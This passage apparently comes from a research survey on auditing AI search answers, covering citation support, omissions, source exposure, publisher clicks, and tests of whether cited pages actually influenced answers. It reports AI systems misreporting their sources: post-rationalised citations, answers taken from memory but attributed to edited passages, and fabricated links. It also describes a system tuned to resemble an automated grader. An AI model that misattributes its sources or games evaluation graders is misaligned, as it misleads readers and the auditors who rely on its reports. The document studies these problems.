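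The choice of pages probably matters more. In the four-claim answer about the weedkiller, suppose the vet's page also states that most dogs recover within a day. Checking each claim against all the cited pages would then find support for all four claims. Checking only the attached pages, as citation recall in the strict sense requires, would find support for three. Xu and colleagues' approach of checking all the cited pages is the better test of whether the system had any evidence for a claim. But if the fact is on one of seven other pages, that is little help to a reader who opens the attached link and doesn't find it there.

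The treatment of advice, which may be the most important part of a health answer, could also widen the gap. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. Xu and colleagues told their extractor to skip advice to the reader, so their method would never have tested that instruction.

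Some other differences work in the opposite direction. Agnoli and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting a paragraph as supported if at least half of its factual sentences were. Their handling of unreadable pages also raises the support rate, because a statement with one unreadable page stays in the sample only when another page supports it. Separating these effects would require applying both methods to the same overviews.

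The 56.7% figure is higher than citation recall for the medical overviews because it covers only statements with a citation. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting those as unsupported lowers the supported share to about 40%, excluding the 2,618 statements that the researchers couldn't settle. Overviews with no citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). This difference was much smaller among short questions, so question length probably explains part of it.

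### Supported claims can be false

Citation support measures whether a page agrees with a claim, and the page may be wrong. The AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner before his fight cited a satirical Facebook post that said he had won. An auditor who checked the claim against that post would have recorded it as supported.

Xu and colleagues' method would probably have flagged this claim, but only because their crawler happens to skip Facebook. The model would have seen only the other pages, none of which reported a win for Paul. With the post included, the label could have been anything from Clear to Ambiguous, depending on whether another page said explicitly that the fight hadn't happened yet. The weather answers, by contrast, were probably true, but the saved pages didn't support them.

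To measure truth, an auditor needs a standard independent of the citations. For HealthBench, doctors wrote a marking scheme for each question, with points for what a good answer should include and deductions for harmful content. For example, an answer loses eight points if it advises taking a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 apply these schemes to the overviews. On a test sample, the model agreed with doctors slightly more than doctors agreed with one another.

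The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy, though most of the lost points were for missing content. On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. For 2,065 questions, however, doctors had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one of these claims. General checks evidently miss errors that an expert would know to look for.

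Support and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Overviews without sources scored about the same on accuracy and completeness (40.4%) as those with sources (39.2%). One possible reason is that Gemini writes much of the answer from what it learned in training and makes little use of the cited pages, but whether a page influenced a claim can't be determined from these scores.

The lack of a correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each overview had only about four statements that HallOumi could score, and it disagreed with people on 19% of the statements they checked. Errors of that size would hide a modest relationship. A better test would check whether the attached pages contained each harmful claim that the doctors had anticipated. If they did, Google would need to choose better pages, but otherwise better pages alone might not help.

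### Can the systems identify where a passage came from?

Accuracy is easier to measure when the question has a known answer. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published such a test, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review. The researchers copied an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers. They gave every excerpt to eight search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They could check the answers to all 1,600 queries against the original articles.

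The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries and rarely indicated uncertainty, according to Fortune (2025). eWeek's *Musk’s Grok 3 ‘94% Inaccurate’* (2025) reports that the error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones, and some tools made up links. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee that the company's product would cite the publisher correctly.

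These figures don't estimate how often the tools got ordinary questions wrong, because few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. They also can't show that traditional search is better at the task, because the researchers deliberately chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. The articles were therefore easy to find, which makes the failures harder to excuse. All eight tools have changed a great deal since then, so anyone who wants to apply the numbers to current products would need to repeat the test first.

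Some of the tools cited syndicated or copied versions of an article instead of the original. These links would pass a check of citation support because the copy contains the same words, but the original publisher would lose the credit and the visit. An audit of attribution therefore has to record who published the linked page as well as its content.

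## What does an answer leave out, and how much attention does each source get?

An answer can mislead by omission even when its citations support every claim. The weedkiller system retrieved ten pages, six with warnings and four that called the product safe, but cited only those four. Its answer might contain no unsupported claims, but the reader would never learn of the warnings. Someone looking at the same ten pages in a ranked list would probably have noticed at least one warning.

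### One answer in place of ten results

Kirsten and colleagues tested how much disagreement a list of results shows by labelling Google's top ten results for their 209 yes-or-no questions in the same way as the generated answers. Of the generated answers, 74% took a clear position (55% affirmative and 19% negative) and 26% were mixed. All ten ranked results had the same label for only 16% of the questions.

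These figures are hard to compare directly because a single answer always has one label, while ten results have many chances to differ. The mixed label also covers text that takes no position, so nine results with a "yes" and one off-topic result would count as a split list. The researchers used only each result's title and short extract, which often won't contain an answer. The results therefore probably contradicted each other on well under 84% of the questions. A better test would count how many generated answers mention both positions when the results include at least one clear "yes" and one clear "no".

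Kirsten and colleagues also listed the topics that came up in the systems' outputs for each query and checked which systems covered them. Ranked results covered 78% of the topics on average, and the generative systems between 71% and 78%. The gap was wider for the queries on which the systems agreed least, which tended to be vague, such as "what is an example of inequality?". For these queries, ranked results covered 67% of the topics, AI Overviews 55% and GPT-4o with optional search 48%. Ten results can cover more meanings of a vague query than a short answer, which tends to cover only one or two.

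On controversial subjects, an answer's opening words matter most. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate questions began with an affirmative or negative response, compared with 5.6% of answers from the Gemini API. The questions included whether armies should use robots and whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. Some of these overviews may have given the other side further down, in the part that Google usually hides. A Gemini model generated both sets of answers, so the difference probably comes from how Google set up each product.

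Answers can also leave out doubt. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, sent 11,000 real Google queries to several systems and counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o mini's answers without web search, 1.5% with it, and 1.0% in AI Overviews. Confident words such as "always" and "never" also became rarer, falling from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with it and 0.5% in AI Overviews. *Answer Bubbles* therefore overstates the contrast when it concludes that search removes hedging but preserves confident language. Because the study compares systems with each other, it also doesn't show that the answers were more confident than the pages they cited.

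### When should an answer take a side?

A plain "yes" or "no" is right when the evidence settles the question. For example, the province of Soria doesn't border Navarre, and an overview that says so is better than one that presents both views. The number of pages on each side doesn't reliably show whether a question is settled, because ten websites can copy the same mistake and one eccentric page can contradict a well-established fact.

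Evidence can't settle every question. Scientists can estimate how much a limit on meat would reduce emissions, but not how much people's freedom to choose their food should count against it. Answering "yes" when asked whether meat should be limited therefore involves a value judgment, which the reader may take for a finding. Other debate questions are so loosely worded that a "yes" hardly takes a side. For example, people who want stricter immigration laws and people who want looser ones could all agree that the laws need reform.

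For this reason, the 33.4% figure can't be read as an error rate. To measure one, an auditor would have to sort the questions, before seeing any answers, into those with settled answers, those on which the evidence conflicts and those that depend on values. People with different political views should do the sorting. The auditor could then report how often a system gives a one-sided answer to an open question and how often it presents a settled question as open. Both rates should be reported because a company could reduce the first to zero by making its system never commit to an answer.

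### Conflicting advice for parents

Google sometimes shows an AI Overview and a featured snippet on the same page, which makes any disagreement between them visible. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, searched Google for 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025. AI Overviews appeared for 84% of them and featured snippets for 32.5%. For the 322 questions with both, the researchers compared the two by hand, first using the full texts and then only the phrases Google had highlighted, which may be all a hurried parent reads.

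| Type of conflict | Full text | Highlighted text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct opposites, such as safe and unsafe | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Numbers that don't match | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Other | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| Total | 32.3% | 40.7% |

Only about six of the 322 pairs contained direct contradictions. The "other" category includes pairs that gave different conditions or levels of risk, and some in which one text didn't address the question. Mismatched numbers were most common for questions beginning with "when", affecting 57% of those pairs. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since sources can reasonably differ on how long baby acne lasts. Others are more serious, such as one pair's conflicting guidance on eating feta cheese during pregnancy, because feta can carry *Listeria*, which can cause miscarriage.

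The researchers didn't check the overviews or snippets against medical guidance, so the audit can't show which was wrong when the two conflicted. About three-quarters of the overviews appeared without a snippet, so if these conflicted with good sources equally often, nothing at the top of the page would have alerted the reader.

Hu and colleagues also looked for safeguards, meaning advice to consult a health professional, and found none in 89% of overviews and 93% of snippets. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice. A parent who asks when babies start to smile probably doesn't need to be sent to a doctor. The researchers also reworded yes-or-no questions, many of them about safety, to vary their slant. Between 13% and 21% of the overviews for these questions stressed the need for professional advice, depending on the wording. Doctors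 would have to mark which questions need the advice before these figures could be used to measure failure.

The same set of questions tested whether slanted wording changes the answer. For 118 questions, Google showed an overview for a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. The wording had no statistically significant effect on the overview's tone (p = 0.08), although Li and Sinnamon had found such an effect in other products. The p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and the test did not account for the versions being in matched sets. A test that did might have detected a smaller effect.

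The page code also contained 157 overviews that Google had generated but not displayed. About 16% of these hidden overviews had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the displayed ones. Where a snippet was also present, only 31% of the hidden overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the displayed ones. The hidden overviews often included anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. Google therefore seems to filter some overviews after generating them, and the conflicts in the table are those that remained after this filtering.

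### Listing the facts an answer should contain

Omissions are hard to see in the answer itself, so auditors need a separate list of what should be there. In nugget evaluation, assessors list the facts, or nuggets, that a good answer would contain. They mark each as vital or merely useful (the official label is "okay"), and then check the answer for each one:

| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
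|---|---|---|
| Keep dogs off the grass until the product is dry | vital | fully |
| Drying takes longer in cool or damp weather | vital | partly |
| Call a vet if a dog has licked the wet product | vital | no |
| Watering the lawn too soon makes the product less effective | okay | fully |

strict vital recall = vital nuggets fully present / all vital nuggets = 1/3 = 33%

Recall would be 50% if the partly present nugget received half credit. Citation support could still be 100%, because every sentence in the answer could match its source.

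The main public test of this kind is part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST, a US standards agency, runs every year. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Teams had to answer 105 long requests, including one about the effects of sport on society, each in at most 400 words with citations from a fixed collection of web pages. Language models drafted the nuggets from relevant passages. In the more careful versions of the evaluation, NIST's assessors then edited the nuggets, and in the most careful version they also checked the answers by hand.

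The track also groups nuggets by subtopic. A subtopic counts as covered if the answer fully states at least one of its nuggets, vital or not. In the paper's worked example on sport, the answer fully stated one of the three vital nuggets, for a score of 33%. It also stated a non-vital nugget about community identity, so it covered two of the four subtopics, for a score of 50%.

In the 2025 results, even the retriever with the highest recall found only 24% of the known relevant passages in its top 100, according to assessors' judgments on 22 of the requests. The shortfall is less serious than it seems, because many passages repeat the same facts and some requests may have had more than 100 relevant passages. The track also found that automated and human relevance judgments produced similar rankings of the competing systems but differed more on individual requests, so automated judging is safer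 for comparing systems than for criticising a single result.

*Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports that in RAGTIME, another TREC 2025 track, improving the nuggets that a system generated for its own use raised its nugget recall from 0.27 to 0.33, so even the better version missed about two-thirds of what the assessors wanted. It also reports that filtering the system's citations raised its automated score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, but the filter resembled the automated grader's own procedure. When people judged citations in the RAG track, versions of the system scored between 0.59 and 0.80. Developers can evidently tune a system to score well with an automated grader without it scoring as well with people.

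Nugget recall also doesn't penalise false statements, and without a word limit it rewards long answers. The choice of vital nuggets needs as much scrutiny as the score. On the weedkiller question, an assessor who left out the nugget about calling a vet would raise the answer's recall from 33% to 50%. On a debate question, a list drawn up by one side would give full recall to an answer that gave only that side.

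### Which cited sources contribute little?

A system can cite a source and take almost nothing from it. Huang and colleagues tried to measure this for GPT-4o mini with web search and for AI Overviews, using 1,100 queries for each. They split every answer into single facts, about 16 per answer, and each cited page into chunks of roughly 100 words. A smaller language model estimated the probability that each chunk supported each fact. A page's score for a fact was the score of its best chunk, and the page's coverage, p_k, was the average of its scores across all the facts in the answer.

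To measure how evenly an answer draws on its K sources, they calculated the average distance from the mean coverage, p̄:

EC = (1/K) × Σ_k |p_k − p̄|

Equal Coverage (EC) is the average distance between each page's coverage and the mean. If three pages have coverage of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and EC is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/3 = 0.27. A score of zero means that every page supports the answer equally. AI Overviews averaged 0.177 and GPT-4o mini 0.164, but on the 338 queries that both systems answered, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

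The differences between types of source were larger. The table shows how far each type's coverage was above or below the average for the sources in the same answer, in percentage points:

| Type of source | GPT-4o mini with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 |
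| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 |
| Social media and forums | – | −22.1 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that AI Overviews cite sites such as Reddit and Quora but use little of their content, so the list of sources looks more diverse than the text is. For the weedkiller question, the figure for negative pages would be more worrying, since warnings tend to be negative.

However, the effect of length comes largely from the method. A long page has more chunks, so one of them is more likely to match a fact by accident. If each chunk had a 5% chance of a false match, a page with two chunks would have a 10% chance of at least one, and a page with 20 chunks would have a 64% chance. When the researchers averaged over the chunks in a smaller sample instead of taking the best one, the deficit for short pages shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1 in AI Overviews and disappeared in GPT-4o mini's answers.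 If the forum pages were mostly short, the same problem could explain part of their deficit too.

Coverage is also an imperfect measure of use. It shows how much of the answer a page could support, and ignores anything on the page that the answer left out. If five pages each supplied two of an answer's ten facts, each page would have a coverage of only 20%, although the system had used all five. This may be why AI Overviews, which cited more pages per answer, had lower average coverage than GPT-4o mini (0.447 against 0.500). To study omission, an auditor would also need to split each page into facts and check how many of them appear in the answer.

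### Exposure without a ranked list

The exposure formula for ranked results assumes that each position holds one page. In a generated answer, a sentence can cite three pages, and one page can support sentences in several places. Readers can also absorb a page's information without noticing its source, so attention to the information no longer implies attention to its publisher.

The formula's shares also add up to 100%, which hides any fall in the total. Agarwal and Sen ran a randomised experiment in January and February 2026 to measure that fall (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026). They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people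 in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

An overview appeared, or would have appeared, for about 42% of searches. For those searches, the results were:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, excluding adverts | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on adverts per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The overviews reduced clicks by 38%, a figure revised to 39.8% in June, according to PPC Land. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that didn't trigger an overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Across all searches, including those without an overview, the group that saw Google as usual made 0.52 clicks per search, 19% fewer than the other group's 0.64.

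Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. When an overview appeared there, the first ranked result received 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23. Overviews further down made no difference, but Google chose where each overview appeared, so the searches may have differed in other ways too.

Few of the remaining clicks went to the overview's own sources. Agarwal and Sen report that citations inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that figure refers to searches with an overview, it amounts to about three clicks per hundred such searches.

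Google disputes that publishers are worse off. Its head of Search writes in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that people are searching more than ever. In the experiment, people who saw overviews did not make significantly more searches, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out 22 extra searches per person over the two weeks, on an average of 98. Two weeks is also too short to show whether overviews gradually lead people to use Google more. The experiment is stronger evidence against Google's claim about higher quality clicks, because visitors stayed on websites for about as long, and left immediately about as often, whether or not they had seen overviews. The two groups also rated their searches equally highly.

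A third group of 295 people had all their searches redirected to AI Mode. They made 0.36 clicks to outside websites per search. Many uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so the people who stayed may not be typical, and Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

### One answer, four measures

The experiment measured the total loss, but an auditor may also want to know how an answer divides attention among its sources. Take a 100-word answer about the weedkiller:

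| Sentence | Words | Cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The product is safe for dogs once dry | 20 | manufacturer |
| 2. Symptoms of poisoning and what to do | 50 | vet |
| 3. A local case of a sick dog | 15 | newspaper |
| 4. How long other owners wait | 15 | newspaper, forum |

Citation share counts each link once. Word share credits a page with the words in the sentences that cite it, divided equally when a sentence cites several pages. Position share does the same, but halves the weight with each successive sentence. For click share, suppose readers click these citations 50 times, and 25 of the clicks go to the forum because they want to read about other owners' experiences.

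| | Citation share | Word share | Position share | Click share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 20% | 20% | **53%** | 20% |
| Vet | 20% | **50%** | 27% | 20% |
| Newspaper | **40%** | 22.5% | 17% | 10% |
| Forum | 20% | 7.5% | 3% | **50%** |

A different source comes first on each measure. Citation share is the easiest to calculate and the easiest to distort, because a company can change it by adding links without changing the text. Word share is closer to what a reader takes in, but splitting the last sentence equally is a guess, because all of it might come from the forum. Position share depends on how quickly readers stop reading. If they read to the end, the weights should be equal, and the newspaper would come first with 37.5%.

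Clicks record real behaviour, but they leave out everyone who reads the answer without clicking, and outsiders usually can't see click data. Clicks are also scarce. At three per hundred searches, collecting the 50 in this example would take more than 1,600 searches. A page that the system read but didn't cite scores zero on all four measures.

A fairness standard would have to specify which kind of attention it protects. Suppose experts rate the manufacturer's and the vet's pages as equally relevant, so that each deserves the same exposure. Measured by position, the manufacturer received twice as much as the vet, but measured by word share, the vet received two and a half times as much as the manufacturer. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing the answer could accuse the system of favouring either one. Clicks are probably the right measure for a publisher that depends on advertising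 revenue. For a health agency that wants people to know the symptoms of poisoning, word share is closer to what matters, even if nobody visits its website.

The standard would also need to define merit and specify which pages to compare. If a university's page contains the same warning as the vet's, the answer needs to cite only one of them. Requiring a link to both would be fair to the university but would make the answer longer without making it more informative. Alternating between them from one answer to the next would be fair on average, as it is for two equally good ranked results. If the comparison included only cited pages, a system could meet the standard without ever citing small publishers, so it should probably include every relevant page the system retrieved, where the search trace is available.

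Finally, the standard would have to set a baseline for total clicks. An overview that cut every source's clicks by 38% would leave their shares unchanged, so it would not violate a rule that covered only shares.

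## Did the cited page shape the answer?

Someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves two pages. One says that the capital is Berlin, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. The chatbot answers "Berlin" and cites the first page. The citation passes any check that the page supports the answer, but the model could almost certainly have given the same answer without retrieving anything, so the page may have had no effect.

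Wallat and colleagues, who use this example, call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the page and the page both supports the statement and causally affected it. They call a citation post-rationalised if the model answers from parametric memory and then looks for a page that agrees. A reader who opens the nightlife page can see that it is a bad source, but a citation to the other page looks the same whether it is faithful or post-rationalised.

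A page can also cause a claim without supporting it. If a manufacturer tells owners on its page to keep dogs off the lawn for two days and the model misreads this as two hours, the page caused the claim but contradicts it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused it. A faithful citation must identify a source that both supports the claim and caused it.

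Post-rationalised citations may do little harm to a reader who only wants to check a fact, but they matter more when the evidence changes. If the manufacturer withdraws its safety claim, a system that relies on the page should change its answer, while one that relies on memory could repeat the old answer and find another page to cite.

### Where "up to 57%" comes from

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model trained for retrieval-augmented generation. The model answered real search questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a short cited statement from the answer, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. They reasoned that if the model cites a document just because it contains those words, it is matching text to an answer it already has.

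| Document that received the statement | Cited afterwards |
|---|---|
| Random | 12% |
| Judged relevant but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 55% |

The paper's experiment measured how often a model cites a doctored document. An auditor wants to know how often an ordinary citation points to a page that had no influence on the answer. The experiment didn't measure that, so it doesn't establish the abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. A model could cite the doctored document because of the added words more than half the time and still have taken every original answer from the retrieved passages.

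The 57% is also the highest of three results, all from one model and one set of questions. The percentages appear to exclude the 30–37% of reruns in which the original statement didn't come back. For random documents, the model cited 116 of 936, but the researchers had built 1,344 such tests, so it cited the document in about 9% of all tests. They didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same documents without the added words.

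### Later replications

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with the missing control. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its context.

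The table shows how often this happened on four datasets, after subtracting the rate without the added words:

| Passage that received the words | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| From another question | 10.8% | 4.4% | 7.6% | 2.1% |

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the added words, the model cited 100% of these passages, because the researchers had chosen ones it already cited. With the words, it cited 79–90% of them somewhere in its answer, so that high rate is not in itself evidence of post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

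The NQ questions come from the same source as the original experiment's questions, yet the rate for retrieved but uncited passages fell from 57% to 14%. Counting a citation anywhere in the answer raises the newer figure only to 17.8%, so most of the gap probably comes from the model, the prompt or the choice of passages.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was three points worse on RAGTruth. The study could have missed changes smaller than about seven points, and the agents couldn't run their own searches during the tests.

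It is less clear that the added words reveal post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the words are in the doctored passage, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions when it cites that one. The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article about him and then cited the wrong passage. The safer conclusion is that matching words can make a model more likely to cite a passage.

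### Changing a fact on the page

An auditor can test whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or the model's memory by changing a fact in the passages and asking the question again. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this in *Cited but Unused*, replacing a number, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages. When they moved the first iPhone's release to 1967, the model gave the date as June 29, 1967, so it had used the passages. When they changed a date for the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still answered that the empire began in 1037, so it had used its memory. It also cited two of the passages, although neither contained the 1037 date any longer.

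Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. The four largest models attached citations to 89–100% of these claims, about as often as to claims from the passages. The rate depends on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
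| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model should reject an absurd date, so the smallest change gives the most useful estimate. In about a quarter of cases, the larger model repeated the false value, gave the true one and flagged the source as apparently wrong. The test wasn't designed for such answers, and Abbas and colleagues counted them as coming from the passages.

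The first version of the test produced rates roughly twice as high because it changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A model could read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to have remembered it. An auditor who edits pages has to change every copy of the fact, including any in the question.

Abbas and colleagues also report that automatic checks of citation support did no better than chance at identifying claims made from memory. They argue that a model working from memory picks a passage that agrees with the claim. The edited passages disagreed with memory, so this doesn't explain their result, though it is a good argument about ordinary pages. For one model, the cited passage contained the claimed number for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the claims from the passages. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups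 almost perfectly, so the checks were also failing to detect whether a passage supported a claim.

The test works only for answers that share a number with the passages. These made up about 70% of answers on the main dataset and under 22% on the other two. The test also shows only whether a model follows the passages or its memory when they conflict, and in an ordinary search they usually agree. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but it still followed the edited passages for 191 of them. So a model's ability to produce a fact from memory is weak evidence that it ignored the page.

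### Removing a page and asking again

A removal test leaves a page out of the context and checks whether the answer changes. Because answers also vary by chance, one rerun isn't enough. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) generate four new answers without the information being tested. They call the information influential if the original answer matched it and at most one of the four new answers does. They call it non-influential if three or four match, and they don't score the case if two match.

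Four reruns are enough for a large experiment but too few to judge a single page. Suppose a page makes no difference, and the model gives the answer the page supports half the time, with or without the page. The original answer then matches with probability 1/2, and at most one of the four reruns matches with probability 5/16. Both happen in about 16% of tests, and in those tests the rule would wrongly call the page influential.

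Removing a page also shortens the context and moves the other pages, which can change the answer by itself. To allow for this, an auditor can remove an irrelevant page of the same length as a placebo. Here is a hypothetical result for the vet's warning about the weedkiller, with 100 answers in each condition:

| Context | Answers that include the warning |
|---|---|
| All ten pages | 80% |
| Without the vet's page | 30% |
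| Without an irrelevant page of the same length | 70% |

Removing the vet's page lowers the rate by 50 points, but removing any page of that length lowers it by 10. The effect of the vet's page is therefore about 40 points (about ±13).

In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one model rewrites the retrieved passages before another answers from them. They blanked out either the correct answer in the rewritten text or, as a placebo, a random phrase of the same length. In one setup, blanking out the answer lowered the second model's score by 40.7 points out of 100, while the placebo lowered it by 12.5. Without the placebo, they would have overstated the effect of removing the answer by almost half. Across all 12 comparisons, removing the answer lowered the score by 28 to 64 points more than the placebo did.

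The text that replaces the missing words can also affect the score. On one dataset, masking the answer with a standard symbol gave a score 4.1 points higher than the original passages did, which suggested that rewriting helped in some other way. Four other replacements, such as the phrase "the answer was removed", gave scores 3.3 to 7.8 points lower than the original passages did. An auditor should try several replacements before believing a small effect.

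Deleting a single sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences that remain. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a text says that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John.

Changing what a source says avoids some of this, because the number of sources stays the same. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes an experiment that independently varied whether each of four sources was favourable. A source's share of the influence is its effect divided by the sum of all four effects, which would be 25% if the model weighed them equally. A source that made a claim without support had a share of at most 25%. When the researchers added a valid method and statistics, its share reached 77–92% in marketing and public health.

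### When either of two pages is enough

Removal tests can fail when pages repeat each other, which web pages often do. Suppose that the manufacturer and a university both say the weedkiller is safe once dry, and that the model gives this answer whenever it has at least one of the two pages. Write v for the probability of the answer. With neither page v is 0, and with either one or both it is 1. The removal score for the manufacturer's page is then:

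v(both) − v(university only) = 1 − 1 = 0

The university's page also scores 0, so the test seems to show that neither page mattered. But removing both changes the answer completely.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by adding the pages one at a time in every possible order. A page's value is the average change in v when it joins the pages already there. If the manufacturer's page comes first, it raises v from 0 to 1 and the university's page adds nothing. In the other order, the university's page adds 1 and the manufacturer's page adds 0. Each page therefore has a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

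Shapley values have a blind spot of their own. Suppose the answer is that dogs can go out after two hours, and the model needs one page for the drying time and another for the safety advice. Each page again gets 0.5:

| Situation | Removal score of each page | Shapley value of each page |
|---|---|---|
| Either page is enough | 0 | 0.5 |
| The answer needs both pages | 1 | 0.5 |
| The model answers from memory | 0 | 0 |

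An auditor who calculates both removal scores and Shapley values can tell essential, redundant and useless pages apart. With removal scores alone, redundant pages look the same as useless ones, and with Shapley values alone, they look the same as essential ones.

The main drawback of Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. Ten pages have 1,024 possible combinations, so 25 answers for each would mean generating 25,600. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the exact calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a method that requires less computation, which is to add the texts in a random sample of orders.

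*MaxShapley* (2025) proposes a faster method for dividing credit among the sources of a generated answer. It splits the answer into key points, scores how well each source supports each point, and calculates Shapley values from those scores. This could be a reasonable way to pay publishers, but it can't establish faithfulness, because a page can score highly for supporting a point that the model could have made without it.

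### Estimating the influence of every sentence

Context attribution methods estimate how much each part of the context contributed to an answer. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, first generates an answer from the full context. It then makes about 32 reduced versions of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half, and calculates how probable the original answer is with each version. Finally, it fits this model:

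log(f / (1 − f)) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i v_i

Here f is the probability of the original answer, v_i is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if not, w_i is the sentence's score, and b is a constant. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, and 32 versions of the context can be enough even when it has 98 sentences. In tests on two small open models, ContextCite matched or beat simpler methods, including removing one sentence at a time. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite identified them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

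Redundant sources are a problem here too, because a page affects v only in versions of the context that leave out every other page with the same fact. If either of two pages is enough, a plain linear fit to v gives each a weight of 0.5, which seems right. With five such pages, the weight of each falls to 1/16, while its Shapley value is 1/5. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend checking the fitted model's predictions on a few versions of the context that were left out of the fit.

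ContextCite can also miss a source that influenced the answer indirectly. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the page with the birth date may hardly affect it. If the model already learned a fact in training, a page that supports it gets a low score, which is correct for contributive attribution but could surprise a reader.

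Abbas and colleagues edited passages to classify claims as coming from the passages or from the model's memory. They then ran ContextCite on the same claims, and it distinguished the two kinds no better than chance. They suggest that removing a passage measures how much it raises a claim's probability, which can be very little when other passages or the model's memory supply the same fact.

Converting the scores to shares can make a claim from the model's memory look as if it came from a page. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that counts one of k passages as used if it has at least 1/k of the total positive score. If any score is positive, at least one passage meets that standard, even when the score reflects only a tiny random effect.

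### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that nobody can judge faithfulness from a model's inputs and outputs alone. They gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones made the model start a citation.

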